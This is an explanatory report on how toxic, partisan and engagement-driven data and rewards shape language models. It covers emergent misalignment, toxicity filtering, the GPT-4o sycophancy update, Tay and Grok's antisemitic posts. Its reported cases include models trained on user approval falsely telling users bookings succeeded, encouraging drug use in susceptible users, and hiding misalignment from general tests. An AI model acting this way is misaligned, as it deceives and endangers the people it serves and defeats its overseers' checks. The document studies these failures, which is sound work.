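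Larger models might resist the effect better, and the appendix has one test of this. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B, which has nearly nine times as many weights as Llama 3 8B, on the short, popular posts. Its score without step-by-step reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7 on ARC-Challenge and from 82.4 to 80.1 on an easier set of questions. Llama 3 8B had dropped 5.9 points from its original ARC-Challenge score, so size made little difference. The researchers didn't train a control copy of the 70B model, so some of its loss could have come from further training of any kind, though the control posts had lowered the 8B model's ARC-Challenge score by only 1.3 points. The appendix gives no safety or personality scores for the 70B model, which is also much smaller than today's leading commercial systems.

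### Whether the popular posts were hostile

The researchers did not select the junk posts for hostility. A short joke or a footballer's birthday greeting with 501 likes would have qualified as easily as an insult. The researchers checked for hostility afterwards by running automatic classifiers over 5,000 posts from each set.

The short, popular posts were angrier than the long, ignored ones, with an average anger score of 0.016 against 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their toxicity averaged 0.052 against 0.031. The relative difference in anger is large, but both sets contained very little anger. The comparison can't establish that popular posts are angrier in general, because the two sets differed in length and the researchers did not publish the same scores for random posts.

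The hostility of the posts is unlikely to be the main cause of the personality changes, because similar amounts of it went with opposite changes. Posts that met the second definition of junk, GPT-4o-mini's label, were about as toxic (0.054) and nearly as angry (0.013) as the short, popular ones, and more toxic and angry than their own controls. Yet in Llama 3 8B, training on them raised agreeableness from 70.6 to 82.0 and slightly lowered narcissism. With the short, popular posts, agreeableness fell from 75.3 to 64.3 and narcissism more than doubled. Xing and colleagues treat the toxicity and anger of the posts only as possible contributors.

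The study is also weak evidence about feeds, because a post's popularity depends on its author's fame and its own merits as well as on Twitter's ranking. To isolate the effect of popularity, a follow-up could match posts for length and for the size of the author's audience. It could also train several copies of the model on each set of posts to see how much the scores vary by chance. To find out whether the models had become more hostile, it would need to have them write about people on the other side of a dispute and have someone rate what they wrote, which this study did not do.

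## What hostile and partisan text teaches a model

Xing and colleagues chose their junk posts because they were popular and short, and few of those posts were hostile. Other researchers have trained models on text chosen because it was toxic or partisan, which tests the effect of hostility more directly.

Suppose a training set contains the hospital thread. Tom replies, "You're a liar, and so is everyone in your party", and a moderator then writes, "Removed for abuse." To predict the moderator's message during pre-training, a model has to learn to distinguish abuse from other replies. To predict Tom's reply, it has to learn what angry people write after an accusation, so it can produce abuse when prompted with a similar accusation. If enough of the training text resembles Tom's reply, the model may also become abusive when nothing in the prompt invites it.

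A model can do one of these things without the others. A model that recognises abuse well could help to moderate a forum. A model that continues an insult with another insult may still explain photosynthesis politely.

### Toxic continuations of ordinary sentences

For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 100,000 sentences from an open copy of WebText, cut each one in half and had language models continue the first half 25 times. They also trained copies of GPT-2 further on either toxic or non-toxic web pages. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 continuations as probably toxic.

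| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After more non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After more toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

These percentages look high partly because the model gets 25 attempts. They imply that, without a prompt, about 1.6% of the original model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.4% after training on non-toxic text and 10% after training on toxic text. The comparison is still good evidence that training on toxic text makes a model more toxic, with or without a toxic prompt.

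The prompt also strongly affects how toxic the output is. Even after training on non-toxic text, GPT-2 usually produced at least one toxic continuation of a toxic prompt. Another model, CTRL, lets the user choose a style by putting a label such as "Wiki" before the prompt. Given only the "Wiki" label, it was much less toxic than the other models, but with a non-toxic prompt added, its chance of a toxic result was 44%, close to theirs.

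None of these models had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the rates don't describe today's chatbots. Researchers still used the same prompts in 2025, in the two experiments described below, but the models they tested had only one billion weights.

### Partisan text without the hateful posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues asked how partisan text that isn't openly hateful affects a model. They collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and from Reddit, and used a classifier to remove hateful passages. They then further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on each of the six collections.

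They measured the effect with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people on a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10. They gave RoBERTa each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "disagree".

The models generally moved towards the politics of their new text, but most of the shifts were small. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the ends of the scales.

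So a model can pick up political positions from text that has passed a hate filter. The compass test can't measure whether it also picks up hostility to the other side, because the test's statements are about policies and values. Hostility expressed in polite language might well have passed the filter.

Partisan text also affected how well the models detected hate speech against different groups. Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech, and their overall accuracy stayed within one point of the original's. But the left-wing Reddit copy scored higher than the right-wing one on hate speech against Black people (89.8 against 88.0) and lower on hate speech against white people (85.1 against 86.9). Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models are better at detecting hatred of dominant groups such as white people and men. For men, that is true only of the copies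 trained on news, and the right-wing Reddit copy had the lowest score of all.

### When narrow bad examples change the whole model

Fine-tuning can change a model much more than these political shifts. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved badly when asked general questions unrelated to code, most clearly GPT-4o and one Qwen model. Some answers recommended enslaving humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

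The effect largely disappeared when researchers presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore argues that the models must have learned from the intent the examples implied.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with advice instead of code. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. GPT-4o-mini judged 17% to 35% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% for copies fine-tuned on good advice.

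Not every model reacts this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem. Vetter's study used different training examples, which may explain why all four of its models were affected, but it used only one training run for each condition.

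A misalignment rate also doesn't measure hostility, because it combines different kinds of behaviour. A rate of 20% could come from hostile answers or from friendly but dangerous advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and thirteen datasets, points out that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

### A pattern that was already there

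The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens something the model had learned in pre-training. As a model processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a second network to break these lists down into "features", patterns that tend to go with a recognisable theme. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found several features that correspond to badly behaved characters, including one that the researchers named the "toxic persona". (The name describes a pattern in the numbers, and doesn't imply that the model has a personality.)

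Vetter and colleagues found that the models trained on harmful advice had stronger features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to break the rules, and weaker ones for refusing requests and acting as an assistant. To test whether these features cause misalignment, they changed them directly. Strengthening one feature in a well-behaved copy of Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only 25 of the 126 features they selected had this kind of effect, but features picked at random almost never did. Strengthening a feature for the assistant's role in a misaligned copy of Llama reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

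*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides stronger evidence that the pattern exists before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed a small set of persona-related directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model without the harmful fine-tuning raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%.

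### Whether ordinary hostile posts could do the same

If models learn the pattern in pre-training, ordinary hostile writing may be one of its sources. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that activated the harmful features most strongly. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and many blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any topic. The search can't show that such pages created the features, and the models' real training data is not public.

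The researchers then fine-tuned models on some of these pages, with an invented user request in front of each. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and about a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. When the researchers instead fine-tuned models on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the pages as inspiration, up to 10.8% of the models' answers were misaligned and few were incoherent. The question-and-answer format or the machine-written style caused part of this misalignment, because pairs based on random pages also had some effect. In Gemma 3, the rate was 4.0% with those pairs, compared with 10.4% with pairs based on the selected pages.

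Tom's reply differs from the examples that cause emergent misalignment, in which an assistant harms somebody who has asked it for help. Tom is one member of the public insulting another, and his reply is a tiny part of the pre-training data. There is no good evidence that ordinary hostile posts in pre-training cause emergent misalignment, and Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written text has caused it.

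A developer who fine-tuned a model on social media threads would come closer, because the model would learn Tom's reply as its own answer. The experiment with web pages doesn't rule out an effect in that case. A reply is a more natural answer to a question than a web page is. The judge also didn't count incoherent answers as misaligned, which could have hidden some of the damage. Testing human-written replies would help settle the matter.

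It is also unclear how well developers can repair a misaligned model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data reversed the misalignment. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that such training can hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original bad examples. If the same is true of hostility, a chatbot could pass ordinary tests and still become abusive when a conversation resembles a political quarrel.

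Cleaner pre-training data does not necessarily prevent the problem either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models, including one pre-trained on filtered data and one pre-trained with extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

### What a model loses when developers remove toxic text

Filtering works better against ordinary toxicity, but it can make models worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective at different settings. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after the researchers fine-tuned every model on examples of that task. Models trained with a reversed filter, which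 removed the least toxic pages, recognised toxicity best.

| Version of C4 | Text kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +1.7% |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0 |
| Lightest toxicity filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Middle setting | 86% | −1.2% |
| Strictest toxicity filter | 61% | −2.7% |

The strict filters may have lowered the question-answering scores by leaving less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the reversed filter also had less text and did better. A light filter seems to lower these scores only slightly.

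Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, the open training set. Without the books, models produced 6.2% less toxic text by the paper's combined measure and were 1.3% worse at recognising it. Without the pages linked from Reddit, the drops were 5.2% and 1.5%. Removing the part that the paper calls "social", about 1% of the data, made almost no difference to either. Books and web pages therefore contributed more toxicity than social text did in that training set, though this could differ in a collection with a lot of social media.

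### The 4chan experiment

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should sometimes keep toxic text in training data because it makes toxicity easier to suppress later. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights, on a fixed amount of web text from the C4 dataset plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

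Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap, and rare concepts may get especially poor ones. For two directions of length 1, written v₁ and v₂, the overlap is:

overlap = |v₁ · v₂|

The overlap between two concepts is 0 when their directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. Li and colleagues define a concept's "entanglement" as its largest overlap with any other concept. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with bodily illness. Pushing the model's activations 5 units away from toxicity would also move them 4 units along the illness direction, which could make its medical answers worse. With an overlap of 0.1, the same push would move them only half a unit along that direction. Li and colleagues argue that training on more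 examples of toxicity gives the concept a more separate direction.

They tested this in a tiny model that had only four dimensions to represent twelve patterns. As they added more examples of the rare patterns, those patterns became less entangled. They did not measure entanglement directly in OLMo-1B, but simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's activations more accurately after it was trained on 4chan data. Accuracy improved by only about one percentage point on average, though it improved more in some parts of the model.

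The table compares toxicity scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. "Steering" means moving the model's activations away from the toxicity direction while it writes. DPO is a method of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Later correction | C4 only | C4 plus 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
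| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any correction, training on 4chan data made the model more toxic, as expected. After every kind of correction, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean one, although the gap after ordinary fine-tuning was less than two points. Strong steering gave the best toxicity score, 2.6, but it also raised the 4chan model's uncertainty about each next token from the equivalent of 14 equally likely options to about 25. Weak steering caused almost no such increase, so its result is more impressive.

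The paper also reports that toxic training made the steered model harder to attack with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts, compared with 46% for the steered clean model. The difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

The benefit for steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and the researchers say developers would have to find the right amount for their own models. OLMo-1B is also very small. Larger models have more dimensions in which to separate concepts, so they may gain less from extra toxic text. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at the scale of a commercial model.

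A newer filtering experiment had contrasting results, though on a different subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pre-training data and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They could still align the filtered models on medical topics, which suggests that developers can sometimes control how a model handles a subject without first training it on the unwanted text. This may not hold for toxicity, because it is a manner of writing that can appear on any topic.

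### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Developers can also keep toxic text but mark it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each passage during training. The model learns both kinds of writing, and developers later start its prompts with the "good" marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) summarises the earlier paper as finding that this method led to lower toxicity than fine-tuning in models with about 100 million weights.

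Labels have worked less well elsewhere. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further with toxicity labels, the chance of a toxic result after a non-toxic prompt fell only from 48% to 44%, whereas training on non-toxic text alone cut it to 23%. Li and colleagues tried two forms of labelling from the start of pre-training. Both roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen but barely reduced it on RealToxicityPrompts. Labels may work better when a model learns them throughout pre-training, but the model can still write abuse if prompted to.

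Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to teach models to recognize harmful text without learning to produce it. In the simpler version of their method, the model reads the whole hospital thread, but the training software skips the step that would make the model more likely to produce Tom's insult. The software still trains the model to predict the moderator's "Removed for abuse", which encourages it to learn what the insult means without directly training it to imitate the insult.

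They tested this by continuing the pre-training of OLMo 1B on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed *Dolma*'s toxicity filter. These models recognised toxicity better than a model trained on the same text in the usual way, and produced much less of it. The advantage remained after instruction tuning. They also trained another copy with the toxic sentences removed from such documents, and it got no better at recognising toxicity. This result supports Li and colleagues' view that toxic text itself is useful, because it makes it less likely that 4chan helped merely by adding informal conversation.

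The experiment also shows that a document filter can throw away a lot of harmless text. Of the 212 million Reddit tokens, 97 million were in sentences the classifier rated not toxic, and only 34 million were in sentences it rated definitely toxic. Another way to keep the harmless text is to rewrite the toxic parts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training on rewritten text greatly reduced a model's toxicity but slightly lowered the quality of its writing.

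### Whose writing the filters misjudge

All these methods need a way to identify toxic text, and the usual classifiers make systematic mistakes. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that these classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". One reason is that the classifiers rely heavily on particular words.

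Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, checked how four filters used on pre-training data treat mentions of gender and region, but not dialect. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction, so the bias depends on the filter. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read, but the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not a general error rate.

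The effect of such a mistake depends on the method. If a filter removes a friendly conversation in African American English, the model trains on less of the dialect. If developers label the conversation as toxic, the model learns to associate the dialect with abuse. If they use Wang's method, the model may learn to read the dialect but not to write it. Correction after pre-training can go wrong in the same way if developers use the same classifier to measure improvement. The hospital post contains no insults, so all of these methods could miss it.

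## Chatbots rewarded for approval or exposed to live posts

A developer could remove every insult from a training set and still produce a chatbot that encourages people's anger, because models also learn from how people react to their answers. If Tom asks a chatbot whether the woman who wrote about the hospital is a liar, he may well press thumbs-up for "yes" and thumbs-down for "probably not". A model trained to get more thumbs-up has a target much like a feed's ranking score. But training changes what the model writes, while a ranker can only choose among posts that people have already written.

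A chatbot can also pick up hostility from posts it reads while composing an answer, with no training at all.

### From votes to preference labels

To train a reward model, a developer needs pairs of answers with the better one in each pair labeled. Reddit has a huge number of questions with several scored replies. Researchers at Stanford used them to build Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of 385,563 pairs from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to law. Each pair contains two direct replies to the same post, and the label shows which one Reddit users preferred.

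The higher score doesn't always identify the preferred reply, because earlier replies have had more time to collect votes. Suppose somebody asks why the council closed the hospital. At nine o'clock one person explains the budget and ends up with 60 points. At eleven another writes "Because they despise us" and gets 40. The explanation may have won only because more people saw it, so the dataset leaves this pair out. If the scores were the other way round, the later reply would have won despite its late start, and the pair would go in with "Because they despise us" as the better answer. (One line of the dataset's documentation states this rule backwards, but the rest of the documentation fits the version given here.)

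The rule corrects for a head start but not for herding. Reddit shows scores publicly, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so a reply may stay ahead partly because it was already ahead. The researchers warn that people who voted without seeing the scores might prefer different replies. They also required both replies in a pair to have at least 2 points, so the replies readers liked least never appear, even as the less preferred option.

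A common type of reward model gives each reply a number, r, and turns the difference between two replies into a probability:

probability that readers prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% if the numbers are equal and 88% if A leads by 2. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the labels as well as possible, and the developer can then score answers that nobody has voted on. The Stanford team trained a model with three billion weights on these pairs and some others, and it picked the preferred reply 72.8% of the time. Models trained on one forum did badly on unrelated ones, so they had partly learned the tastes of that forum.

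The researchers chose well-moderated forums where readers value helpful answers, which probably kept out most of the hostility. Change My View, where people invite others to argue with their opinions, is a partial exception and supplied 41,646 pairs, or 11%. The researchers caution that the preferred reply isn't necessarily more accurate, and that the labels aren't suitable for teaching a model to avoid harm. They give no figures on whether the preferred replies were more hostile.

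### Training for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win approval and measured what else changed. The models had eight billion weights each, and their tasks were selling products, campaigning for politicians, and posting about the news.

For the news task, a model wrote two posts about each of 1,024 articles. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 users, each with a short biography, who read both posts, wrote their thoughts and chose one. In the simpler training method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the post that most users chose. In the other, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the users' thoughts. They then compared the trained and original models on 1,024 new articles.

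The paper's best-known result, from Qwen trained with text feedback, is that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The first figure means that simulated users chose the trained model's posts 57.5% of the time, 7.5 points above a tie, not that the posts got 7.5% more likes. The second is the relative increase in the share of posts that GPT-4o judged to contain disinformation, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. One of these posts put the death toll of a bombing at 80, where the article had said at least 78.

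El and Zou repeated the experiment with users described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version on the news task, and the relative change in disinformation.

| Model and training | Wins, users with biographies | Disinformation | Wins, users with demographic profiles | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chosen posts | 55.4% | +139% | 52.4% | −12% |
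| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | +189% | 55.7% | +77% |
| Llama, chosen posts | 52.8% | −15% | 55.1% | −25% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | −29% | 55.8% | −3% |

Approval rose in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in only three. Some of the variation in disinformation is probably noise, since the original Qwen model's rate was 1.66% in the first set of experiments and 2.70% in the second, before either audience had influenced it. The rise from 1.66% to 4.79% looks too large to be explained by which articles and posts the researchers happened to test, but the other rows show that training for approval doesn't reliably make a model less truthful.

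The election results are more consistent and more directly related to hostility. GPT-4o checked campaign messages for populist rhetoric, which sets the people against a corrupt or dangerous enemy, and found more of it after training in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. With biographical users, the rate rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to about 25% for Llama. In one example, the original model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions said he was fighting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. That example clearly shows both populism and out-group animosity, but the two aren't quite the same, since a populist message can attack bankers without attacking the other party.

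The simulated audience is a weakness of the experiment. All 20 users were GPT-4o-mini given different descriptions, so they may have had similar preferences, and El and Zou acknowledge that language models can favour writing that resembles their own. The users also saw only the two posts and not the article, so they couldn't reject a post for giving a false death toll, as a real reader who had seen the news might have.

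El and Zou tested one of the trained models, a Llama, on people, who preferred its product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulation reflects people's preferences for product descriptions, but El and Zou ran no such test for news posts or campaign messages, on which people have stronger opinions and more knowledge of their own. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X to compare ways of promoting verified news. They recommend such simulations only for early testing, before trials with people, and the same caution seems right for El and Zou's simulation.

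(El and Zou's subtitle calls their result "emergent misalignment". They mean that harm appeared as a by-product of competition. They did not test whether it spread to unrelated questions, as it did in the experiments with insecure code.)

### Users who reward bad advice

Unlike El and Zou's models, which wrote for many people at once, a chatbot usually writes for one person, who may have told it a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a model learned to use such information against some of its users.

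The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and had simulated users give its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model to make the approved answers more likely and the others less likely, then had the updated model chat with more simulated users.

In one test, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to dislike hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. A model trained this way would presumably tell the woman that the politicians had laughed at her town, and tell Tom that she had made it up.

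The most important result comes from therapy-like conversations in which users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In one version, only 2% of users would approve if the model encouraged them. The model learned to encourage that 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice.

A simplified example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of sensible advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sensible advice earns 98 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2. To earn all 100, the model has to tell the two groups apart and give each the response it approves of. The reward for sensible advice therefore doesn't stop the model from learning to mislead the other two users, as long as something in the conversation identifies them. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions hinted that the susceptible ones were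 gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers left out that particular hint.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some tests. In the booking test, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk people out of their trips, which the filter often let through.

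Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on tests of flattery and on RealToxicityPrompts. A model can warmly encourage someone to take drugs without using toxic language, so a developer who monitored only toxicity could miss the problem completely.

All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people behave similarly. That is a fair argument that the danger exists, but it can't show how common the danger is. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one small model.

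### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented commercial case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the responses went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

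OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of w, the totals are:

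honest: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

When w is 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering answer scores 0.78. Once w passes 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher overall, although the honest answer's lead on the main signal is unchanged.

OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Because OpenAI gave no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI more broadly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a comment included in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe said he thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands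 all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI's testing before the release missed the fault for a related reason. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI had trained the model partly to be liked, so their approval was poorly suited to revealing the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the users' reactions.

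Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday, the company began returning users to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let personality problems block a launch, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

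### Why one kind of target can produce flattery or outrage

Training or ranking for a recorded reaction can produce both flattery and outrage, even though flattery pleases readers and outrage often infuriates them. The result depends on who reacts and how the system counts disapproval.

The person who rates a ChatGPT answer is usually the person who asked for it. If the answer contradicts the user, they can press thumbs-down, which counts against it, so the easiest way to improve the score is to agree with them. A public post, by contrast, has many readers with different opinions, and on X an angry reply raises the post's score just as a friendly one does. A post that half its readers hate can therefore score higher than one that everybody mildly likes.

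The same sentence can flatter a user and provoke other people. If a chatbot tells Tom, "You're right, she's a liar, and her party is full of them", it flatters him. If he posts the sentence under the woman's message, it becomes an attack, and her friends will probably answer it. So rewarding a chatbot for approval can make it more hostile to third parties while making it more agreeable to its user. This may partly explain the "fueling anger" in OpenAI's account, though the company didn't say whom the users were angry with.

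Changing what a chatbot is rewarded for could also change how it learns to behave. If a company rewarded long conversations rather than thumbs-up ratings, a chatbot might learn to provoke arguments.

### What Microsoft disclosed about Tay

A chatbot that reads users' posts can become abusive much faster than one that learns from ratings. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that wrote like a young American woman. Microsoft took it offline within about a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. People often cite Tay as an AI that learned hatred from the internet.

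Microsoft's disclosures support a more limited account. Peter Lee, a vice-president of Microsoft Research, wrote that some users had made a coordinated attack that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that the company had failed to prepare for it. Lee's explanation doesn't identify the vulnerability. Durusau (2016) quotes the passage in *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* and asks what it was. A Microsoft spokesperson was not much more specific, saying that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

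eWeek also reported that Tay first parroted users and later produced offensive messages of its own. Parroting needs no learning, because the software only has to copy words out of the message in front of it. To explain the later messages, Microsoft would have to say whether Tay stored phrases from earlier conversations and reused them, whether the company's software updated the model during the day, or whether users simply found prompts that drew out something already there. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* noted. That suggests some form of learning, but it was advertising copy, and a chatbot can also seem to improve because it remembers a user's earlier messages.

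Tay is therefore weak evidence about training on social media. It also shows little about engagement ranking, because users sought Tay out and caused the trouble on purpose.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The Grok episode is clearer, because xAI published the instructions it blamed. X users can mention Grok in a thread, and it replies from its own account. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online, according to the AFP report in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

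The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes a statement in which xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours. The company then ran experiments to find which lines were responsible, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced its findings on his blog.

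xAI identified three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, the wish to be engaging sometimes overrode Grok's core values, and the instruction about tone made it reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

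Suppose Tom's furious reply sits under the hospital post and somebody asks Grok to comment. The thread is in Grok's context, so an instruction to match the thread's tone would make Tom's insults the example to follow. The instruction may have seemed reasonable because in a gardening thread it might only have made Grok chatty.

One of Grok's instructions mentioned engagement. That instruction could affect Grok without anyone counting its replies or likes, because the model had already learned from human writing what "engaging" posts look like.

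xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* likewise reports that the company blamed the prompt and not the model. That is a reasonable description of what changed on 7 July, if xAI's account is accurate, since the company says it stopped the behaviour by removing code. But the instructions didn't contain praise for Hitler. The model had to be able to produce it, and its safety training had to give way when the context pushed in that direction. Giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models would show how much depended on Grok. xAI's statement named the lines but gave no results from its experiments, so outsiders have to take its word for which ones mattered most.

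Grok's case also differs from GPT-4o's in how the problem was fixed. OpenAI had trained the unwanted behaviour into GPT-4o's weights, so new instructions could reduce it, but the company had to restore an older model to remove it. xAI could remove the old code and keep the same weights. xAI said it had also restructured the system and would publish the new instructions, which lets outsiders check for similar lines, although they still can't tell which threads will trigger unwanted behaviour.

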